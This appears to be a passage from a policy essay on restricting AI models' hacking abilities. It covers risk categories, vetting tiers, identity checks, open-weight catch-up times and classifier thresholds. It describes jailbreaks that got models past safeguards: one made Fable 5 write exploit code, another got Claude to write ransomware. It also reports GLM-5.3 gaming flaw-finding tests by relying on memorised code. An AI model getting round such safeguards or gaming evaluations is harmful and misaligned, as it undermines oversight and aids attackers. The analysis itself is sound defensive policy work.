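High-risk dual use covers daily work such as penetration testing and exploit development, in which security professionals imitate attackers. It also includes bug bounties, so most of what a bounty hunter does is in a blocked category. Anthropic says legitimate work in this category differs from harmful work in who does it and with what authority. It planned to block the whole category on Fable 5 until it had better ways to give access only to people it knew to be trustworthy.

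Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic intends to allow many of these requests, although a large share fall inside the safety margin. Benign use includes secure coding, installing patches, reading logs and taking malware apart to see how it works.

The line between high and low risk changes over time, at least for finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic blocks searches for flaws that other widely available models could not find and allows searches for flaws that many of them could. Its draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which are prompting methods that get a model past its safeguards, uses the same comparison. For example, Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool, became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find it just before then would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero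 today because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

### One request under all three

Suppose the clinic administrator asks a model to write an exploit for a publicly announced flaw and run it against her own booking server.

Under managed access, whether a user can get an exploit from the model depends on their tier. A user without security credentials gets the filtered public model, while a vetted researcher who asked for the same exploit would get it.

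Linder and colleagues rate a similar request, to scan code and write exploits for any flaws, as a meaningful contribution to an attack. By their definitions, the risk in her case is probably medium, since the script would work on any server with the same flaw. The work is at practitioner level, the benefit is moderate because the script concerns a single flaw, and few defenders outside security firms do this work. Their permissive policy allows requests with these ratings, and the other two prohibit them. The middle policy would also allow the request if the raters judged the benefit significant and such requests quite common. Their rating of how common it is would depend on whose work they had in mind, since a penetration tester does this every week.

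On Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers should block her at once, since writing an exploit is high-risk dual use however old the flaw is.

| Basis for the decision | Administrator | Vetted researcher | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed access: the user's tier | Filtered | Allowed | Moving her to a higher tier |
| Linder and colleagues' middle policy: the request | Refused | Refused | Higher ratings for benefit and frequency |
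| Anthropic's Fable 5 categories: the type of activity | Blocked | Blocked | Moving exploits for known flaws to low-risk dual use |

None of the three methods checks whether the server is hers, although doing so would largely settle the matter. Managed access relies on the person's record instead. Linder and colleagues disregard her claim because a thief could make it too. Anthropic agrees that authority is the deciding factor, but its classifiers can't detect it.

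I think Anthropic's treatment of exploits is the hardest to defend. If a company allows the search for a flaw because other models can find it, the same reasoning should apply to an exploit that other models can write. An exploit is closer to an attack than a description of a flaw is, as Anthropic would likely reply, but that difference matters less when the attacker can get the exploit elsewhere.

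### What a restriction buys

A restriction is worth having while it prevents more harm than it causes. As a hypothetical example, suppose public access to a capability would let attackers do an extra $10 million of damage a month, and keeping it from unvetted defenders costs them $4 million a month in attacks they could have stopped. The restriction then saves a net $6 million a month.

Now suppose an open-weight model with the same skill appears after g months. Most attackers switch to it, but a fifth of the damage still depends on the company's model, perhaps because some attackers don't have the hardware to run the open one. The restriction then prevents $2 million of damage a month. If defenders find it harder to switch than attackers do, it still costs them $4 million a month, for a net harm of $2 million. Over a year, the net benefit in millions of dollars is 6g − 2(12 − g), or 8g −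 24, which is zero if the open-weight model arrives after three months.

AISI has measured how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break into step by step. Open-weight models that performed about as well as closed ones were released four to seven months after them, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) found that this gap had broadly held. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses the research group Epoch AI's own index of hacking ability, gives an estimate at the upper end of AISI's range.

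| Open-weight model | Closed model at about the same level | Test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI's short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | AISI's short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | AISI's cyber ranges | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Best closed models of the time | Epoch AI's index | 6–7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | Three new AISI ranges | 4–5 months |

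In the invented example, a year's restriction is worth $40 million if the open-weight model appears after eight months and $20 million if it appears after five and a half months. These two gaps are the midpoints of AISI's two ranges. If the company instead lifted the restriction as soon as the open-weight model appeared, the restriction would be worth $48 million and $33 million, respectively.

The gap is the time open-weight models take to catch up with a given closed model, and by then the companies have released better ones. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found Kimi K3 well behind the strongest closed models. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading models.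 On 41 tasks that required exploits for the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, it never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code. The leading models reached that stage on 20 tasks on average. The newest closed models could therefore still do things that no open-weight model could, and restricting those abilities would still have been useful.

The tests have weaknesses that bias the results in different ways. AISI did not tune the open-weight models for best performance, so the true gap may be a little shorter. The ranges have no active defenders, which makes every model look more dangerous than it would be against a well-run network. Models can also score well by remembering code they have seen before. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that the security firm Irregular planted flaws in open-source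 code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had partly relied on its memory of the original code. Irregular saw closed models do the same, so memory inflates the scores but may not change the gap much.

Open-weight developers can't vet users after publication, so they can restrict a skill only by weakening the model for everybody. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this before it released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). The Next Web reported in October that the change lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%. The weakened model also matched Mythos 5 on AISI's new cyber ranges.

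### Why Fable 5 disappeared for 18 days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested could write the exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much older model. The bypass had unlocked some capabilities within the safety margin,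 but none that were unique to Fable 5.

Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government let some US organisations back onto Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

Honest programmers got a stricter filter because of a bypass that gave attackers nothing new. Anthropic has an interest in describing the bypass as minor, but anyone with access to the other models can repeat the comparison. The government may still have had reason to worry, because one bypass might lead to a worse one, and in the first days nobody could be sure how much this one allowed. Anthropic and several partners drafted the jailbreak scale to give companies and governments a common way to judge the next case.

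### The case for tight limits

The best argument for a tight restriction is that it gives defenders time. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reports that members of Project Glasswing used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By September, GLM-5.3 could also build complete exploits. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) reports that the model succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. People who downloaded GLM-5.3 could not exploit any vulnerabilities that Glasswing members had already repaired.

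Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the fix, and publishing the fix can reveal the flaw. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, studied the period when a Firefox fix is public but has not yet reached users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from the victim. A head start that ends when the software maker publishes its fix is therefore too short for those who update slowly, as smaller defenders often do.

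The head start may also be shorter than the company promised. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated attack on a company in two of ten runs, compared with three for Mythos Preview. No model before Mythos had completed it. However, GPT-5.5 was a closed model with its own filters, so its release helped attackers less than a downloadable model without safeguards would have.

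Attackers have also misused models that companies host. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it called GTG-1002, which it linked to the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Linder and colleagues see the case as an example of how safeguards can fail when they judge each request separately, because requests that look minor can add up to an attack. The group used a hosted model even though Anthropic could monitor it, which suggests that the group thought the model was worth the risk of detection. Anthropic could then close the accounts, but no company can cut off someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer.

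The more a vetted account can do, the more criminals will pay for a stolen password or a false identity that gives access to it. Vetting can't fully solve this, since a stolen account has already passed. Tight limits on each account reduce what a thief gains. This argument is based on how criminals treat other valuable logins, and there is less public evidence for it than for the misuse of ordinary accounts.

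Some direct evidence suggests that gates hinder attackers. In Fasano and colleagues' simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic was comparing a competitor's product with its own, but government testers at AISI also found that safeguards barely slowed the open-weight models they tested. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but asking again was enough to get past the refusal. These tests show that a good gate makes one model harder to misuse, but they can't show how many attacks it prevents, because an attacker who fails with Claude can try another model.

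### The case for loose limits

Attackers have cheap substitutes for restricted models. AISI estimated that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to Pogorelec, GLM-5.3 refused none of the 13 attack scenarios that Irregular gave it. Some honest researchers can also switch to these models, but the clinic administrator probably can't set one up. Once a good substitute exists, restricting the hosted model may therefore hinder her more than it hinders a competent thief.

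GLM-5.3, one of the substitutes, completed only three of Irregular's 13 scenarios, although that was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. An attacker blocked from using Claude may therefore end up with a tool that fails more often.

Open release has also caused less visible damage than some people feared. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who pointed out on 6 October that more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. This is useful evidence, but a month is a short time, and victims usually can't tell which model an attacker ran locally.

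Some defenders already depend on open-weight models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, replies that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

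Papadatos is probably right about hospitals, but his point supports different policies for different abilities. Restricting a new ability that no open-weight model has gives hospitals time they badly need, but restricting one that gangs already have only keeps hospitals' own staff from using it. Gangs already have the ability to prove that a well-known flaw is exploitable on one's own server. As recently as July, building new exploits for the latest browsers was a new ability that no open-weight model had.

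### Exempting an activity: the Wassenaar controls

Export controls on hacking tools at first restricted honest researchers, and were later changed to accommodate them without vetting anyone. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among about 40 states on exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added controls on tools for creating, delivering and commanding "intrusion software", which gets past a system's defences to take data or change how the system runs. They wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments.

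The controls also covered technology for developing intrusion software, which could include a detailed explanation of how an exploit works. A researcher who found a flaw in a foreign company's product might therefore have needed an export licence to tell the company about it. In 2015 HP pulled out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of legal complications. When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rules that year, it received more than 250 comments, most of them critical. It dropped the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

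In December 2017 the members agreed that the technology controls would not apply to "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them, so that they can resolve it. The exemption depends on what someone does with the information, so an unpaid volunteer has the same protection as a large security firm. The United States put its rules into force in 2022 with a broader licence exception for security tools. Exporters lose that exception if they know or have reason to know that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

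An AI company could write a similar exemption for confirming a known flaw on a system that the user controls. It could ask the administrator to place a short code on her server, as issuers of website certificates already do, and let the model test only that server's address. This would verify that she controls the system, which the other methods do not check. An attacker who had already taken over the server could also place the code, but he would gain little from the test.

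The comparison with export law has limits. Under export law, people decide for themselves whether they qualify and the state can prosecute them if they lie, but an AI company can do little more than close an account. A disclosure exemption also works best when there is someone to report to, so it fits the bounty hunter better than the administrator, who may test her server and tell nobody. Correcting the Wassenaar text took four years, much longer than open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

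### When to relax a restriction

The clearest sign that a company should lift a restriction is that an open-weight model can do the restricted task about as well. The company can check this by running its blocked tasks on the best downloadable models, as Anthropic did with Amazon's findings, and it should compare the results task by task. In July, Kimi K3 got partway through many browser exploits but never completed one, which supported lifting restrictions on the early steps and keeping them on the last.

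The head start that a restriction gives defenders has served its purpose once the fixes have reached users. The share of affected machines with the fix installed is a better measure of this than the number of vulnerabilities found. If fixes have stalled because a volunteer maintainer has no time, extending the restriction won't help, but giving the maintainer access to the model might.

Better controls are another reason to relax restrictions. Anthropic said it blocked all high-risk dual use on Fable 5 because it lacked a good way to identify trustworthy users. As its vetting improves, that reason gets weaker for anyone who can pass. A more precise filter can also let more harmless work through without missing more attacks. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company revised its biology filter after launch so that it triggers on many fewer harmless requests.

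A company has the same lopsided incentive as a bank, so it may ignore signs like these. It could guard against this by setting an end date when it imposes the restriction. Because the gap is four to seven months, a review after four months would be reasonable. The restriction on each task would then lapse unless the company could show that its model still did something the open-weight models could not.

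## Deciding who qualifies and checking identity

While a restriction is in place, the company has to decide who is exempt from it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish their requirements for applicants. Each requirement reduces a particular risk but also excludes some honest people who can't meet it.

### What an applicant has to supply

Applicants must first prove their identity. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, but not photocopies, expired cards or digital IDs. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* sets similar rules and lets each person verify only one account. These checks make it harder to come back under a new name after a ban or to run ten vetted accounts at once, but they can't show what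 a person will do next. They also shut out people who have no current ID or can't safely let a company connect their legal name to their security work.

An organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI may compare these with official business or tax records and screen the organisation for risk. This catches impostors and invented firms, but it excludes groups that do real work but are not legal entities, such as many open-source projects.

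Proof of security work guards against applicants who have a genuine passport but lie about their job. Anthropic requires Defense Access applicants only to describe their work, though evidence speeds up the review. It prefers links it can check independently, such as a certification directory or a public bug bounty profile, and warns that a LinkedIn page or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must match the applicant's name.

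Red Team Access takes more. A testing firm needs one of these in its own name:

- a recent credit for finding a flaw in CVE, the public catalogue of known software flaws
- authority to issue CVE entries itself
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams
- a testing accreditation, such as the one from the industry body CREST

A smaller firm with none of these must have a registration showing that it has been in business for at least a year. It also needs public information about its services, two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house team must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. These requirements favour people with a public record of their work, and a good tester may have little to show because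 much security testing is confidential.

OpenAI weighs identity, risk, intended use and "the applicant's ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", but publishes no comparable list. That leaves room for unusual applicants, but they can't tell in advance what they lack.

Providers also require account security, because anyone who steals a vetted login gains its access. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key (a small device that confirms a login), and to turn on a setting that disables passwords and email recovery. It warns that a user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently. The setting isn't available on employer-managed accounts, so an employee who does research in the evenings needs a personal account. Anthropic's Red Team tier adds background checks, devices that the organisation controls and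 limits on outgoing network traffic. A two-person firm has to buy or build these safeguards, all of which a bank already has.

Anthropic also keeps the data of everyone in the programme so that it can look for misuse across many requests, including attacks that users split into harmless-looking pieces. Human reviewers check what its automated systems flag. Keeping this data is a problem for researchers who have promised secrecy to a client, and for anyone with unreported flaws in their files, since a record of those flaws is worth stealing. Organisations that already have an exemption from data retention on Anthropic's strongest models can keep it for internal work, but an individual is unlikely to have one.

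Both companies also restrict work for clients, because a vetted firm could otherwise resell its access to people nobody has vetted. Anthropic's approval covers work on an organisation's own systems and independent bug bounty research. A firm that tests other people's systems needs separate approval for each service, and its customers may see only finished work that its staff have reviewed. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* makes an organisation liable for third parties' losses when anyone uses the organisation's credentials in breach of the terms, without the usual contractual limits on a customer's liability. A large company can insure against such losses, but a single stolen credential could ruin a small one.

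OpenAI says in *Request Daybreak Access* that it expects the extra information to reduce the risk of misuse in combination with its other safeguards, but not to prevent all misuse.

### Why individuals stop at the lowest tier

Anthropic has not given a specific reason for keeping individuals out of Red Team Access. An earlier version of its rules said only that individuals were limited to Defense Access "at this time". The controls for the higher tier suggest an explanation. In an organisation, one person can check another's background, manage the devices and approve a test that someone else will run, but a researcher working alone would have to do all of this herself.

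These differences are real, but the rule follows legal form more closely than risk. One recent CVE credit in its name is enough evidence for a testing firm, while a researcher with twenty credits in her own name can't apply. Anthropic sets no minimum number of staff for a firm with such a credit, so she could register a company, have it credited for her next finding and apply through it. She would still have to attest to the security controls, and Anthropic could still refuse, but if it accepted, it would be giving access to the same person who was ineligible as an individual.

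OpenAI's stated policy on individuals has become stricter. When it launched the two tiers on 10 August, OpenAI said both were available to approved individuals. By November, its help pages listed only Daybreak Blue for individuals, which doesn't cover exploit work.

### Three invented applicants

| Applicant | Anthropic: Defense Access | Anthropic: Red Team Access | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty hunter with no published credits | Probably passes | Can't apply | Can apply for Blue |
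| Two-person testing firm, eight months old | Probably passes | Fails on age without an outside credential | Can apply for Blue; may struggle to reach Red |
| Volunteer maintainer with a pseudonym | Passes only by revealing a legal name | Can't apply | Can apply for Blue by revealing a legal name |

The bounty hunter has spent two years in private programmes, whose rules forbid her to name the companies or the flaws. Defense Access doesn't require published credits, and Anthropic lists bounty hunters among its intended users. She needs her ID, a paid plan and a clear account of her work. Her difficulty comes later, when a company wants an exploit before it pays and her tier doesn't let her develop one. At OpenAI, the lack of credits may count against her, since the company considers what applicants contribute to security. The best substitute would be a statement from her bounty platform that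 she has, say, 30 accepted reports and no breaches of the rules, which the platform could give without identifying its clients. She could also earn a public credit by reporting a flaw in an open-source program.

The testing firm has two certified testers and a satisfied client. It meets every condition for a smaller firm except having been registered for a year, which it will meet in four months. It must keep both testers, because two certificates is the minimum. Anthropic would give the firm Defense Access while reviewing the rest of its application. The firm would then need further approval to work for clients, which is all it does. An owner can apply for Blue at OpenAI, but the company's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* directs those who want Red to their account representative, and a firm this small may not have one.

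The one-year rule exists because anyone can register a company in a few days. It is a weak barrier to a patient criminal, who can buy a dormant company with an older registration date. A CVE credit in the firm's name would let it qualify immediately. Anthropic could also accept evidence it doesn't currently list as a substitute, such as the testers' records at their previous employers, which show more about the two people than the age of their company does.

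A maintainer has looked after a widely used compression library for ten years under a pseudonym, and nobody in the project knows his real name. He can pass the AI company's identity check by giving that name, but his record on the library won't help him until he proves it is his. He could do so by publishing a code from the project's account or by signing a message with the key he uses for releases.

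A long record of useful work is weaker evidence of good intent than it looks if the applicant refuses to give a name. In 2024 a developer noticed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems rely on. A contributor calling himself Jia Tan had planted it after more than two years of useful work. An identity check might have deterred a lone criminal, but it would hardly have deterred a government, which can issue real passports to its agents.

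The company could get part of what it needs without his name. Persona, the firm that verifies identities for both Anthropic and OpenAI, offers a service called Checkpoint that confirms a single fact about someone, such as being over a certain age, without passing on the rest. Neither AI company lists this as an option. Checkpoint could stop him opening several accounts if it also confirmed that he had verified only once, but without his name it would be hard to take him to court. A software foundation could also apply as an organisation. Anthropic verifies the organisation and the person who applies, and the organisation's administrators can then add other users. The foundation would be answerable for him and would have to decide how much to find out about him.

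### Countries and failed checks

An applicant's country can rule them out before anyone looks at their evidence. OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?* lists the places where people may use its products. Daybreak is available in fewer of them, and OpenAI's troubleshooting guide doesn't name the excluded regions. Anthropic considers an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The reason for this caution is that a government may be able to order a local firm to share its tools. But the firm can't control that, and the rule treats it much as a bank treats a charity that works in a high-risk country.

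Some people fail identity verification even though their country is on the general list. Alenezi, in *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, describes himself as a certified bounty hunter from Saudi Arabia who works only on authorised targets. He tried about ten times without success, using both his national ID and his passport. A user in South Korea wrote in the same discussion that, after more than 100 failed attempts to photograph his card, OpenAI's system began rejecting him before checking any document. Support staff told him they could not override the result or share the criteria. Outsiders cannot tell whether these users were blocked by faulty software, an unpublished regional limit or suspicion raised by their repeated attempts. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that users in Ukraine also appeared to be blocked, although no sanctions applied.

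OpenAI has admitted to one large mistake. On 19 August, a user in *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* reported that approved access had disappeared overnight. In another discussion on OpenAI's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, several people complained that they had lost access after months without trouble. One said support staff had asked for screen recordings containing highly sensitive information. OpenAI replied there that it had corrected a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the affected accounts. It apologised and told those users to apply again, but did not promise that they would regain access.

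Complaints like these can't show how often verification fails, because people who pass on the first try have no reason to post. In one of them, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher at a large company wrote that Anthropic had approved him instantly but OpenAI had refused him, even though Persona had confirmed his identity. OpenAI approved a colleague on the same team after a few tries. The researcher suspected a bug, because he had first applied through the form for organisations by mistake.

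### What happens to the identity data

Persona stores applicants' IDs and selfies, and Anthropic decides how long to keep the verification data. Anthropic's guide to identity checks gives no retention period. Its staff can view the images, for example to review an appeal, but the company says it does not copy them or train its models on them. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that the privacy policy in force since 8 July also covers templates of facial geometry. According to Biometric Update, when users objected to identity checks on Claude in general, a spokesperson replied that the checks applied to a small number of cases of suspected fraud or abuse. Every applicant to the vetting programme, however, has to go through an identity check.

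In February 2026, researchers found nearly 2,500 of Persona's files on an open server, Gioino (2026) reports in *Discord distances itself from Peter Thiel–backed verification software*. The files showed that Persona could run 269 checks, including searches for news linking a person to terrorism or espionage. Its chief executive, Rick Song, replied that the files contained code already sent to every user's device, and that customers chose which checks to use. According to Malwarebytes' *[updated] Age verification vendor Persona left frontend exposed, researchers say* (2026), Persona later told the security company that the server was an isolated test system and that no personal data had leaked.

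One of the researchers, Celeste (2026), was not satisfied. In *the watchers, pt. 2*, she published her emails with Song and pressed him about a Persona server with "openai-watchlistdb" in its address. Public certificate records showed that the server had been running since November 2023, about 18 months before OpenAI told users about identity checks. She wanted to know who OpenAI had been screening and what it had been screening them against.

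Persona then hired the security firm Trail of Bits to read its code for three weeks. Song (2026), in *An independent code review of Persona's data practices*, says the reviewers found no hidden access for law enforcement and no evidence that the watchlist service did more than compare names, birth dates, countries and addresses with public lists. The code caps the storage of biometric data at three years, but customers can choose a shorter period. That would explain why PiunikaWeb reported a three-year cap in the code when OpenAI's stated limit was one year. Song concedes that the reviewers saw no customer data, and that a company determined to hide something could keep it out of the code. The reviewers also couldn't answer Celeste's question about whom OpenAI had screened, because OpenAI decided whom to screen.

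Applicants have most reason to fear a more ordinary kind of leak. In 2025 hackers stole the government IDs of more than 70,000 users of the chat service Discord. The IDs came from a different contractor, and the victims had written to Discord's support or safety teams. A secure identity vendor doesn't help much if users have to send their documents somewhere else when a check goes wrong.

Some people won't apply at all. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer says Claude found a flaw in his product but stopped partway through fixing it. He read the requirements for an exemption and objected to the passport, the data retention and the wait of several days. He finished the repair with GLM-5.3 on a European host instead. Anthropic now aims to answer Defense Access applications within two days, down from seven business days in early October, which addresses the wait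 but not his other objections. A company that counts only rejected applications will miss people like him and underestimate how many it has excluded.

### Lighter checks for limited accounts

Banks can accept customers who can't prove much about themselves by limiting what their accounts can do. In India, a customer with no official ID can open a "small account" by providing a photograph and a signature or thumbprint made in front of a bank officer. The balance can't exceed 50,000 rupees, and the holder can't withdraw or transfer more than 10,000 rupees a month. The account lasts a year, or two if the customer applies for official ID within the first year.

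It is hard to say how well lighter checks work. The share of Indian adults with an account rose from 35% in 2011 to 80% in 2017, according to the World Bank's Global Findex survey. But in those years the government was also running a huge drive to open basic accounts and issuing a biometric identity number to almost everyone, so lighter checks can't explain the whole gain. Abuse is also hard to measure, because regulators can't count the laundering that banks miss.

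One episode does suggest that criminals use basic accounts when they have a reason to. After India cancelled its highest-value banknotes in November 2016, deposits poured into the accounts that the drive had opened. The Reserve Bank of India feared that launderers were using poor customers to get rid of old notes, so it capped withdrawals at 10,000 rupees a month, with a tighter limit on withdrawing newly deposited money from accounts with incomplete checks. Customers kept their accounts, which is a better outcome than de-risking, which would have closed them.

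An AI company can't copy the cap directly. A monthly limit reduces the total harm from laundering because each rupee moved adds only a little, but a single working exploit can open thousands of servers. A light account for cyber work would therefore have to limit what the user can do and where, for example by confining tests to a server that the user has shown to be hers. The clinic administrator could then get her script without sending anyone her passport.

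Such limits also matter for users who have passed a full check. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, a red teamer's 2026 blog post, compares Anthropic's programme with a bank's know-your-customer check. Anthropic approved the red teamer within days in April but still barred him from writing ransomware. He then got Claude to write some. He concluded that the verification wasn't robust, but the failure was in the limit on what his account could do. A stricter identity check would also have let him through, because he was who he said he was.

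### Letting someone else vouch

Every company currently vets its own users, so a researcher who wants to use two companies' models has to be vetted twice. A shared credential would avoid this. Persona already has a feature called Reusable Persona, which, according to its privacy policy, lets people store identity details in encrypted form and reuse them with other businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic both use Persona, so sharing identity checks between them looks fairly easy. A shared identity check would not have helped the researcher whom OpenAI refused after he had passed Persona's check, because he needed OpenAI to accept Anthropic's judgement of his work.

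When companies vet researchers separately, someone wrongly refused by one can apply to another. If they all relied on one shared credential, a single wrongful refusal would shut her out everywhere, and a thief who stole a credential could use it everywhere too. It would be safer for companies to share approvals but not refusals, so that a refusal by one wouldn't count against a researcher at the others. They would also need a quick way to cancel stolen credentials.

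Professional bodies already vouch for some applicants. Anthropic accepts CREST accreditation and FIRST membership, so a testing firm doesn't have to prove its competence from scratch. But these bodies mostly serve established organisations, the applicants who need the least help. Bug bounty platforms know the people AI companies find hardest to judge. A platform can see how many of a hunter's reports were valid and whether she stayed within the agreed targets, even when the reports are secret. Anthropic currently treats a bounty profile only as supporting evidence for Defense Access.

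I think bug bounty platforms are the most promising choice to vouch for independent researchers, but they earn money from active hunters, so they have a reason to vouch for everyone. The AI company could track how each platform's nominees behave and stop accepting nominations from any platform that was careless. It could begin by letting platforms nominate a few hundred hunters for limited exploit work.

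#### Managed services

Smaller defenders may not need access to a model if someone else can use it on their behalf. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access carries the greatest risk, because a malicious user can try to steer the model. Someone who receives only a patch or a security alert has much less opportunity for misuse. Anthropic therefore lets Enterprise customers scan their own code with Mythos 5 and receive findings and suggested fixes, and it is helping security vendors build the model into their products. ITPro's *OpenAI expands 'Daybreak' cyber program* reports that vendors in OpenAI's similar partner programme use the model in their services without giving customers direct access. OpenAI describes a managed-service version in which the vendor's trained staff operate the model and the customer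 receives the result.

A managed service suits the clinic, which has no security staff to steer a model, but the clinic has to be able to pay the vendor, and the vendor has to want such a small customer. The bounty hunter gains almost nothing, because her skill is choosing what to try next, and a finished report from someone else's product doesn't let her use it. Managed services also give more of the market to the vendors that the AI companies approve. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

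#### Help for open-source maintainers

OpenAI and Trail of Bits, the firm that reviewed Persona's code, run a programme called Patch the Planet, which helps widely used open-source projects fix reported flaws. More than 30 projects, including cURL, Go and Python, had committed to take part when ITPro reported on it. Maintainers in such a programme get expert help, which is often more useful than a less restricted model because many volunteers are short of time. But places are limited, and the maintainer of a small library that nobody has identified as critical will probably not get one.

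Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers secure their software, starting with a few large grants. OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access for defenders with few resources, including nonprofits and open-source maintainers, beginning in the United States. The DropTimes' *OpenAI Includes Open-Source Maintainers in $1 Billion Daybreak Access Commitment* noted in September that eligibility for independent projects was still undefined. OpenAI's application form, *Apply for Daybreak access credits*, says that registering interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model. Credits lower the price for people who are granted access, but they don't help a maintainer who fails the identity check.

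OpenAI has shown that it can approve a trusted category of users without examining each one. Under an agreement that began in October, it approves every verified US government body for Daybreak Blue, including local and tribal governments. Some of those offices surely have weaker security than a careful volunteer with a hardware key. OpenAI could do the same for the maintainers of, for example, the thousand most widely used open-source packages, using each project's release key to verify their identity.

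## Setting the automated filter

Most people who use an AI model never apply for vetting, and many of those who pass still have some requests blocked automatically. The cyber classifier therefore affects far more requests than the eligibility rules do. Its designers must choose how suspicious a request has to look to be blocked. Every setting lets some attacks through and stops some honest work, and because attackers are rare, even an accurate filter blocks more honest people than attackers.

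### The threshold and the safety margin

A classifier of this kind usually scores each request by how much it resembles dangerous hacking, and the system blocks everything above a threshold the company picks. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work, because the scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlap. The clinic administrator and the thief, for example, get the same score if they send the same words. To reduce both kinds of error, the company can't just move the threshold. It needs a classifier that better separates harmless requests from harmful ones.

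Anthropic creates the safety margin by deliberately setting the threshold so that the filter blocks some requests it considers probably harmless. Anthropic explained when it brought back Fable 5 that a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The filter therefore sometimes blocks benign work such as debugging.

The margin allows for the classifier's mistakes, so the system still blocks a harmful request that scores somewhat lower than it should. A wide margin also limits the harm from weak jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks get a user only slightly past the filter, where the tasks are then harmless or borderline. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon bypass in June was a weak jailbreak of this kind.

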